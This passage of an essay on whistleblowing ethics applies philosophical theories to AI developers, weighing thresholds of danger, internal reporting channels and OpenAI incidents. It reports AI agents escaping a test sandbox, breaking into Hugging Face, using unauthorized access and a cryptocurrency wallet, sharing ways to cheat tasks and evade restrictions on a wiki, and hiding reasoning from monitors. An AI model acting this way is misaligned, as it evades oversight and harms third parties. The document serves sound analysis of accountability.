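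The soil analyst meets all of these conditions, so the uninvolved witness is no longer a problem. Quitting doesn't remove the responsibility either, at least if having worked somewhere is a close enough relation, because the former employee still knows about the wrong and it is still going on. Brenkert can also answer Kline, since the public has an obvious interest in people who prevent serious wrongs. The duty covers wrongs as well as harms, so unlike D1, it extends to the IT employee whose managers secretly read private messages.

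Positional responsibility alone does not settle what an employee should do when reporting would ruin them. For Brenkert, the employee also has to consider how reporting fits with the other values and commitments that make up a life of integrity, such as obligations to a family. The harm to the employee therefore counts, but not as a simple sum of losses, because a person may find it easier to live with unemployment than with having kept quiet.

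This account matches how many whistleblowers talk about their decisions, but it is an unreliable test of duty. If integrity means living up to whatever values a person happens to have, a manager who has only ever cared about promotion has little duty to report, while a scrupulous trainee has to risk everything. Brenkert can avoid this by counting only values that a person ought to have. But then the duty depends on what those values are, and we need to know how much weight a person ought to give to the strangers who drink the water. The objection about clean hands also still applies, though less strongly, because the employee again has to consider their own integrity before deciding whether to help.

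### Ceva and Bocchiola on accountability

Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think that both older theories wrongly start from a lone individual facing an extraordinary choice. As Jing explains their view, an organisation is a system of connected roles that can function only if people do what their roles require. When one member abuses a role, the whole organisation is failing, and the other members have a responsibility to help correct it. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may deserve praise but is not a duty. It becomes a duty as part of an organisation's practices of public accountability.

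Bocchiola and Ceva's later article, *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, places this duty in an "ethics of office", which makes the members of an institution primarily responsible for overseeing what it does. The soil analyst is a member and so has to report the folder. The account also explains why employees should normally report internally first, because an organisation can't correct itself if its board first hears of the problem from a journalist. It also handles uncertainty better than Davis's theory does. An officeholder's duty can be to pass on a reasonable suspicion to people whose job is to investigate it, so the officeholder needn't be embarrassed if the suspicion turns out to be false.

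Kline's question also has a natural answer here, which is that the public protects whistleblowers because it wants powerful organisations to answer for what they do. The clean-hands objection is only partly answered. The duty now centres on the organisation's proper functioning rather than the employee's innocence, but the children at the school are still secondary.

Resignation is a harder case for an ethics of office, because someone who has resigned no longer holds an office. Perhaps some responsibilities outlast the job, as a doctor's duty of confidentiality does, but Ceva and Bocchiola would need to explain why the duty to report wrongdoing should.

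Jing objects that the account is too idealistic, because it relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. Intelligence agencies, for example, need secrecy and may commit wrongs systematically. An employee there who reports a wrong to the proper office may be reporting it to the people who ordered it. That employee seems to be left with individual dissent, which on this view is admirable but not a duty, even though outsiders most need someone to speak in organisations like these. Ceva and Bocchiola could reply that a duty of accountability doesn't lapse when an organisation ignores it, and that members may then have to answer to the public directly. That reply is reasonable, but it again leaves an individual to decide alone whether to break confidence, and it raises the same questions about evidence and personal loss that De George's conditions are meant to answer.

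Santoro argues that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and not become a common way of holding officials accountable. He is responding to a related theory, which Ceva developed with Maria Paola Ferretti, of corruption as a breach of officeholders' duty of accountability. One reason to agree with him is that colleagues who expect to report one another may stop trusting one another. This seems a stronger reason against routine leaks to newspapers than against routine internal reports, which can be as ordinary as a pilot logging a faulty instrument.

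The account also fits some employers better than others. Public officials owe citizens an explanation because citizens gave them their powers, but a private employee's powers come from a contract with a company. A firm that a town relies on to test whether its tap water is safe is close enough to a public office for the argument to apply, but a firm that makes garden furniture probably isn't.

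## When a safety problem at an AI developer is serious enough

People rely on an AI developer's account of its own models much as a town relies on the firm that tests its water. But the dangers of AI are harder to establish. Doctors know what lead does to children, and anyone could investigate the crashes in which Ford Pintos burned people. Staff at AI developers often fear a disaster that has no precedent and may never happen, and that their employer can risk without breaking the law.

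The smallest difficulty is that the developer may not have broken any law, since neither D1, which concerns serious harm to the public, nor C3, which concerns serious moral wrongdoing, mentions the law. A jury acquitted Ford over the Indiana crash, but an engineer could still have had good reason to warn people about the fuel tank. Uncertainty about harm is a bigger problem, because D1 applies when a product or policy *will* do serious and considerable harm.

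### Three readings of D1

Suppose an employee of an AI developer learns of two problems. A medical product that runs on the company's model has a flaw that is certain to kill ten people over the next year. A new model's safeguards have a weakness, and there is a 1% chance that someone will exploit it to start an epidemic that kills 10,000.

On the *certainty reading*, D1 holds only if the harm will actually happen. The medical flaw meets this condition, but the weak safeguards almost certainly don't, because 99 times out of 100 there would be no epidemic. This reading worked tolerably well for the Pinto, where the risk was spread over many cars. But a developer may have only one model of a given kind and one chance of a disaster, so the risk doesn't average out. If D1 is a necessary condition, staff would not be permitted to warn anyone about most possible catastrophes. That can't be right,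 since we would expect a mechanic to speak up about a 1% chance that tomorrow's flight will crash.

On the *expected-harm reading*, the employee multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its size. The medical flaw comes to 1 × 10 = 10 expected deaths and the weak safeguards to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the safeguards are ten times as serious. This is an improvement, but the reading sets no lower limit on probability. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a one in 100 million chance of it comes to 80 expected deaths, which makes it eight times as serious as the medical flaw.

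A one in 100 million chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 expected deaths, and a one in 100 billion chance to less than a tenth of a death, but nobody can tell the two chances apart just by thinking hard. An employee could therefore justify leaking almost anything about a powerful model, such as a postponed test or a dismissive email about the safety team, by claiming that it makes extinction very slightly more likely. A manager could justify secrecy in the same way, because the leak might very slightly help a careless rival. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet.

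On the *reasonable-insider reading*, D1 holds if a reasonable person with the employee's information would believe that the danger is substantial and specific. The employee must be able to say which model or practice is dangerous and how it could hurt people. The weak safeguards qualify if the 1% figure comes from, say, tests in which the safeguards failed, but not if it only reflects the employee's general pessimism about AI, which outsiders can share. This reading also helps the careful engineer whose brake turned out to be safe, because D1 no longer depends on facts that nobody could have known at the time.

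"Substantial" is vague, but a fixed probability would be worse, because a 1% chance of a sprained ankle matters much less than a 1% chance of an epidemic. The required probability should fall as the possible harm grows, as long as the employee has evidence about this particular danger.

The word "specific" is harder to apply. Some people worry that a model cleverer than its testers would do damage in a way nobody had predicted, and a strict demand for specifics would rule out warnings about such damage. I think the employee need only specify how control has failed, just as a zookeeper can report a broken lock on the tiger's cage without predicting who will be hurt.

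### Where statutes draw the line

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, an American federal law, already uses similar wording. It protects government employees who reasonably believe they are revealing "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and sets no minimum number of casualties. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a police chief's public warnings about staff shortages, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

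*California SB 53* (2025) uses similar wording and adds numerical thresholds. It protects certain employees of AI developers who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

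Under this definition, the weak safeguards plausibly count, because a 1% chance of a deadly epidemic is a material risk. The medical flaw does not count, although it is certain to kill ten people. A product that killed a thousand people one at a time would not count either, because no single incident would pass the threshold of 50 people.

The wording about probability matters at least as much as the casualty figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the act with the then-proposed version of New York's RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 1% chance is not probable in any ordinary sense, so that standard would also have excluded the weak safeguards.

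Legislators need thresholds that courts can apply and that don't overwhelm an agency with reports. But an employee deciding whether it is right to speak has no reason to treat harm to 51 people differently from harm to 50. Meeting the statutory definition is therefore good evidence that a danger satisfies D1, but falling short of it is only weak evidence that the danger doesn't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

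In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to solve the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage was to computer systems and confidential data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

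The technical report from OpenAI gives these dates:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** Security staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** Responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal service at administrator level, and shut the service down. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
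- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

For an employee on the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May, the danger was already specific, because particular agents had got around a particular restriction. It was less clearly substantial, since an agent looking things up online without permission is much less serious than one attacking another company. By 5 July, someone who knew about all three warning signs would have had a strong case that D1 was met.

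Even if OpenAI as a whole had enough evidence of a specific danger, each employee may have had only a puzzling part of it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen agents using it weeks earlier. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces more of the story, including the executives' reply that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus,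 a prominent critic of the AI industry, compares the case to the Ford Pinto.

The comparison is fair to the extent that managers in both cases had heard about a danger and went ahead. But Ford had crash tests in which the tank ruptured, whereas these two employees had found a missing precaution. A missing precaution can still be a substantial and specific danger, especially when the company switches off other safeguards for some of its tests. Whether this one was depends on what else the employees knew about the models.

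The breach also shows how far a legal threshold can be from a moral one. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A California emergency-services official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", while the Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the breach qualifies under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Most of the categories in the California act require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one that arguably applies covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, and has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An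 employee who used the state's threshold as the test for D1 would have concluded that there was nothing serious to report.

Smaller incidents raise the problem of the mortgage clerk, who sees a few bad documents and cannot tell whether there are thousands. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Neither did much harm, but repeated incidents may reveal a dangerous way of running tests, and D1 covers policies as well as products. The number of incidents alone is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports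 a very large total, but 10,000 harmless attempts to open a blocked web page would be less alarming than one break-in.

### Wrongs that injure nobody

C3 can be met when D1 is not. Suppose a model completes three of ten dangerous tasks in a developer's tests, and a manager changes the published figure to zero. The model later proves harmless because the tasks were much easier than anything a real attacker would face. The company has still lied to people who were deciding whether to trust it, and an evaluator whose results went into the report has good reason to believe C3 is met.

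SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Besides covering dangers, it protects employees who reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act, for example by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to show that the statement put anyone in danger.

A broken public commitment is harder to judge because companies write their own commitments, often loosely. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous", that the group had misread it, and that high cybersecurity risk alone does not trigger those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). An honest disagreement about an unclear sentence is hardly serious wrongdoing. But an insider might have emails showing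 that the people who wrote the sentence read it as the Midas Project did, and that a manager proposed calling it ambiguous only after the launch date was fixed. Those emails would make C3 look much stronger. There is no sign that such emails exist, but only an insider could have evidence of that kind.

Hidden incidents raise the question of who had a right to know. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began to take over a German-language wiki for programmers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some inside the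 company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI says it treated the wiki as another case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and that nobody has a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has signed a European code of practice with deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm, but agrees that the wiki fits neither category well.

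The absence of a reporting rule does not settle whether C3 is met. A moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, and once OpenAI knew whose agents they were, the people who ran the site had a fair claim to be told. A company can reasonably stay silent for a few weeks to check its facts, but not to avoid embarrassment. Even a delay to avoid embarrassment might be too small a wrong for C3 if it affected only an obscure wiki. The delay becomes more serious if the company was meanwhile assuring regulators or customers that it had told them about everything of this kind.

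Delay is also weak evidence of concealment. All four incidents that OpenAI added to its list in October had happened in June, but according to Forlini the company did not know about three of them until August or September. If so, it could not have been hiding those three before then. Such poor monitoring fits more naturally under D1, as a practice that could let something worse go unnoticed.

C3 can cover dangerous conduct too. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong by exposing other people to a risk they had not accepted. A developer that knowingly ran a 1% risk of an epidemic to save a week of testing would be doing serious wrong even in the 99 cases out of 100 where no epidemic followed. On the certainty reading, D1 would fail in all 99 of those cases, but the employee's belief that the company was acting wrongly would still be true, as C6 requires.

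### When insiders disagree

It is often unclear whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. Suppose ten experts at a developer study the weak safeguards. Nine put the chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 10%. The average is 1.09%, or 109 expected deaths. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the tenth expert's estimate, and without it the expected toll would be ten deaths. If the employee simply averages the estimates, the decision under the expected-harm reading depends largely on the most alarmed expert.

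Similarly, if 200 employees know about the weakness and each decides separately whether to disclose it, one who thinks it is serious can release the information even if the other 199 think it is minor. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The dissenter might be right, and may even be the only one who has read the test logs. But a reasonable insider would want to know why the others are not worried before deciding that they are mistaken.

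Reasonable belief does not require a consensus, however. Two doctors can reasonably disagree about whether to operate based on the same scan. An employee who has understood the opposing arguments and still finds the danger substantial can meet D1 on the reasonable-insider reading, even if they are in the minority.

Disagreement of this kind became public in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release the most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new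 safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources may not be typical, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, the split Mills describes is mostly about what to do. Someone who thinks engineers can eventually fix a model may agree that it is dangerous today, and D1 concerns the danger. Keeping a model inside the company is also not enough to make it safe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only, and Anthropic concedes the general point in its answer.

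A feeling that the models are unsafe is not specific, though, and it isn't much of a secret. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An employee who repeats this is joining a public argument. But Mills also reports that, according to the sources, some advanced models hide their reasoning or give human monitors a misleading cover story. Someone with the test records would have evidence of a particular failure of control, which outsiders could not get from the companies' public warnings.

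Disagreement weakens C3 more than it weakens D1. Executives have to make decisions that some experts oppose, and an executive who listens to both sides and honestly agrees with the optimists has not obviously done wrong, even if the optimists turn out to be mistaken. SB 53 similarly exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Some of the employees in Mills's story fear that executives *will* choose profits over safety, but that fear does not meet C3, which requires a belief that the organisation *is* engaged in wrongdoing.

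But a company can do wrong by hiding disagreement among its experts. If a developer told the public that its experts considered a model safe when half of them had objected in writing, it would be deceiving people whichever half was right. Thiokol did much the same the night before the Challenger launch, when it presented a decision its engineers had opposed as an "engineering assessment".

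## Reporting inside an AI developer first

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer has test records that show a danger substantial and specific enough to satisfy D1. Before calling a regulator or a reporter, the evaluator would normally have to tell an immediate superior (D2) and try the other internal procedures as far as is reasonable (D3). How much work this takes depends on the employer's procedures. One well-written report may be enough if a hotline reaches the board within days, while an evaluator whose only option is to ask a manager who has already refused has little left to try.

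### The Right to Warn letter

The current and former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 thought AI companies had no adequate procedure for raising concerns about risk. OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), these agreements also forbade people to mention that the agreements existed, and more than 500 people may have signed them. After the news site Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former staff from them.

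The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, which Saunders quotes and explains. In brief:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it, or punish critics by interfering with vested equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. The company will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
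3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle resembles D3. The signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public. In an example from Saunders, an employee called Eve works for a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. She hears nothing in that time, and then tells a reporter as little confidential information as possible. Without a deadline, the company could keep Eve's report under review until the danger had passed or the harm had happened.

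The process the signatories wanted differs from D3, though, because it would reach regulators and independent experts as well as the board, and Saunders imagines all of them receiving a concern at the same time. An employee could therefore tell a regulator sooner than D3 allows, but would have more channels to try before telling a newspaper. The signatories also say that until an adequate process exists, employees should stay free to report their concerns to the public. D3 is stricter here, which seems right, because a company with no hotline still has managers and directors who can read an email, and one of them might fix the problem.

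Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's Safety and Security Committee. The hotline was then about two months old and the committee about a week old, so employees had little experience to judge either by.

### OpenAI's published procedure

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can take a concern to their manager, human resources, the legal department, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance can send questions to an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot use the system's metadata to identify the person. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Neither measure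 helps much if the details of the report narrow down who wrote it, for example when it describes a test that only four people ran.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and includes deliberate violations of OpenAI's policies on developing AI safely. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. An "AI safety concern" is a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm. The compliance team reviews these concerns with subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the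 concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

Suppose one evaluator reports that a manager deliberately skipped a test that company policy requires, and another reports that a model passed every required test but can still help someone make a dangerous virus. The first report should lead to an investigation and an update within 30 days. On the second, Compliance may find that senior staff already know about the problem and have decided to release the model anyway, and the review can end there. This is understandable, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule virologists, but the procedure can then work as OpenAI designed it and leave the danger unchanged.

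Reports do not automatically reach the board either. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct. Compliance may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". An employee who has only used the Integrity Line therefore can't assume that any director has heard of the problem, and D3 would usually require the employee to try to tell one.

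D2 is stricter than OpenAI's own rules because it requires employees to begin with their immediate superior. OpenAI lets them report misconduct in whatever way is most comfortable and escalate a safety concern to Compliance at any time. It would be odd to say that an employee had wronged the company by skipping a step that the company treats as optional. D2 makes more sense if it requires employees to explain the danger and their objection to someone with the authority to act.

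OpenAI also tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to government authorities, including Congress, without notifying the company first. This weakens the confidentiality argument for D2 and D3, because an employee breaks no promise by telling a regulator if the company has agreed to such reports. But a manager may be able to fix the problem sooner than a regulator could.

Outsiders disagree about how good the procedure is. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the 2024 version sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. After the January revision, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But it also warned that the policy's protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it is unclear how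 separate the people who handle reports are from executives, lawyers and human resources.

### The other developers, and California's requirement

The other developers are harder for outsiders to assess. In January 2026, AIWI still counted OpenAI as the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

- **Anthropic** had shared details of its policy and committed to publishing the rest. The October 2024 version of its safety framework promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Reports about that officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors. The officer would also keep the board informed of substantial violations.
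- **Google DeepMind** is part of Google. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code directs employees to managers, human resources or an ethics and compliance helpline, but outsiders cannot see how the internal policies treat a worry about a model.
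- **xAI** has an unpublished policy. Its explanation, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that the policy only applies to xAI employees.
- **Meta** had not published a full policy. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in late 2025 whether they would publish their policies for AI staff, and neither replied.

The public record therefore doesn't show who at these four companies would investigate a safety concern, or when the board would hear of it. xAI's explanation is a reason why outsiders don't *need* the policy, but it doesn't justify hiding it. Employees can presumably read their own company's policy, so secrecy alone doesn't stop them from satisfying D3, but it does stop independent experts from finding weaknesses. AIWI was able to send OpenAI detailed criticism of its 2024 policy, before OpenAI expanded it, because AIWI had seen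 the policy.

California's SB 53 sets a minimum for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 they have had to provide a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can anonymously report the catastrophic dangers and violations that the act covers. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

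This fills two of the gaps in OpenAI's policy. An employee with a qualifying safety concern gets regular updates on it, and the directors eventually hear about it even if Compliance thinks it is unimportant. But the act only covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product designer who finds the same test records has no right to this process.

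A procedure is also of little use if employees don't trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI campaigns for better policies, so it has an interest in this finding, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or nearly all of them. An employee who distrusts a hotline because managers punished the last person who used it has a good reason to avoid it, but one who has never looked up the hotline should do so.

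Companies could give staff more reason to trust internal reporting by publishing how many reports they receive and what they do about them. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that he wanted to see such statistics, which OpenAI had not committed to providing. Koch also said that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

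### When an employee has tried enough

D3 does not specify how many internal reports an employee must make. This makes it hard to judge the case of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from them. The two employees had explained the danger to people with the power to act and received an answer, which satisfies the looser reading of D2. Whether they met D3 depends partly on whether the directors knew. If the directors didn't know, emailing the Safety and Security Committee was an obvious next step that would have taken little effort.

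An employee has no need to go to the board if the directors have already heard the objection and rejected it. If some directors are hiding the danger, reporting to them would only warn them, as reporting to Patrick Gray, the acting director of the FBI, would have warned the people the FBI was investigating. But executives choose what the directors see, so employees often blame the board for decisions it has never considered. In that case the employee should bypass the executives and report directly to the board.

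According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. An employee with minutes showing that the board released a dangerous model to meet a revenue target would have good reason to think that further internal appeals were pointless. An employee who knows only that the directors listened to both sides and chose to release the model has also exhausted appeals to the board, but has less reason to think that the decision was wrong, so meeting D3 does not help to establish D1.

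A release date can also leave too little time. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious weakness on Monday, and the company plans to release the model on Friday. A 30-day update would come almost four weeks too late, and a quarterly report to the directors could come three months too late. Under D3, the evaluator may do less in these circumstances but must still do something. The evaluator can write to the manager, Compliance and a director on the same afternoon and ask for an answer by Thursday, because D3 does not require employees to try one channel at a time.

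How much the deadline matters depends on whether the company can undo the release. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, engineers can withdraw it or add safeguards the following week. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so Friday is the last chance to act. But AI developers are nearly always about to release something, so an upcoming launch can't excuse every employee from reporting internally. It is an especially poor excuse for someone who knew about the weakness in March and waited until launch week in June.

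The remaining reason to stop reporting internally is punishment. Davis's version of D3 takes danger to the employee into account, so an employee demoted for writing to Compliance need not also write to the board. It is less clear what employees should conclude from a colleague's treatment, especially when the company says it dismissed the colleague for another reason. OpenAI has faced a dispute over why it dismissed an employee at least twice.

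### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets. In a 2024 podcast interview he said he had shown the memo to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

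OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he gave this account of the reasons. The company accused him of leaking because he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers. He had removed a sensitive detail first, and such sharing was normal at the time. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that, without the security memo, it would only have warned him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal, and disputed his description of its security.

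In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the reasons, if Aschenbrenner reported them accurately, looked like the result of an unsuccessful "fishing expedition". He also noted that Aschenbrenner had not signed a letter in which OpenAI staff called on the board to resign, which might have cost him some goodwill. These judgments rest largely on Aschenbrenner's own account, although he said several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that sharing documents in this way was normal.

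Sending the memo to directors was an internal report, not whistleblowing. Aschenbrenner had explained the danger to the company's leaders, had seen an incident that suggested they had not fixed it, and went to the board. If OpenAI punished him for this, it punished him for doing what D3 of the Dominant Theory requires employees to do before they go to outsiders.

Sharing the brainstorming document was probably not whistleblowing either, since he says he wanted feedback on his ideas and was not trying to expose anything. His public criticism of OpenAI's security after his dismissal is more plausibly whistleblowing. By then he had satisfied D3 by taking the problem to the board, whichever side is right about why he lost his job. The disagreement over his dismissal matters more to the colleagues who stayed, because if they had good reason to believe his account, they had good reason to fear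 sending a similar memo.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

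OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR says, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

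Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October with a public letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond their job mandates. They say OpenAI was working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable by human monitors. He says he discussed this work with directors and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

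Korbak says OpenAI told him in a conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

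According to Constantin, later reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

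Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also erase anything that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to care about them. Its policy on raising concerns lists the unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct, alongside disclosing confidential information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI, argues that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. The policy is a partial answer to this criticism, because a company can welcome outside evaluators and still require staff to talk to them through channels it can check.

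On the researchers' account, this was not whistleblowing, because OpenAI had authorised their conversations and talking to outsiders was part of their work. An accountant who answers an external auditor's questions is likewise not a whistleblower. OpenAI has not called it whistleblowing either, and says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The phrase "apparent whistleblowers" comes from a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October.

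If one of them had given Greenblatt confidential information without permission in order to expose a danger, that would have been whistleblowing, and D2 and D3 would apply. Both would be hard to satisfy on Balesni's account, because he says he believed senior people supported his work, so he could not point to an objection the company had rejected. The more support an employee has inside the company, the weaker the case for going outside it in secret. A disclosure made only to get a colleague's technical opinion might have broken company rules, but it would not have been whistleblowing.

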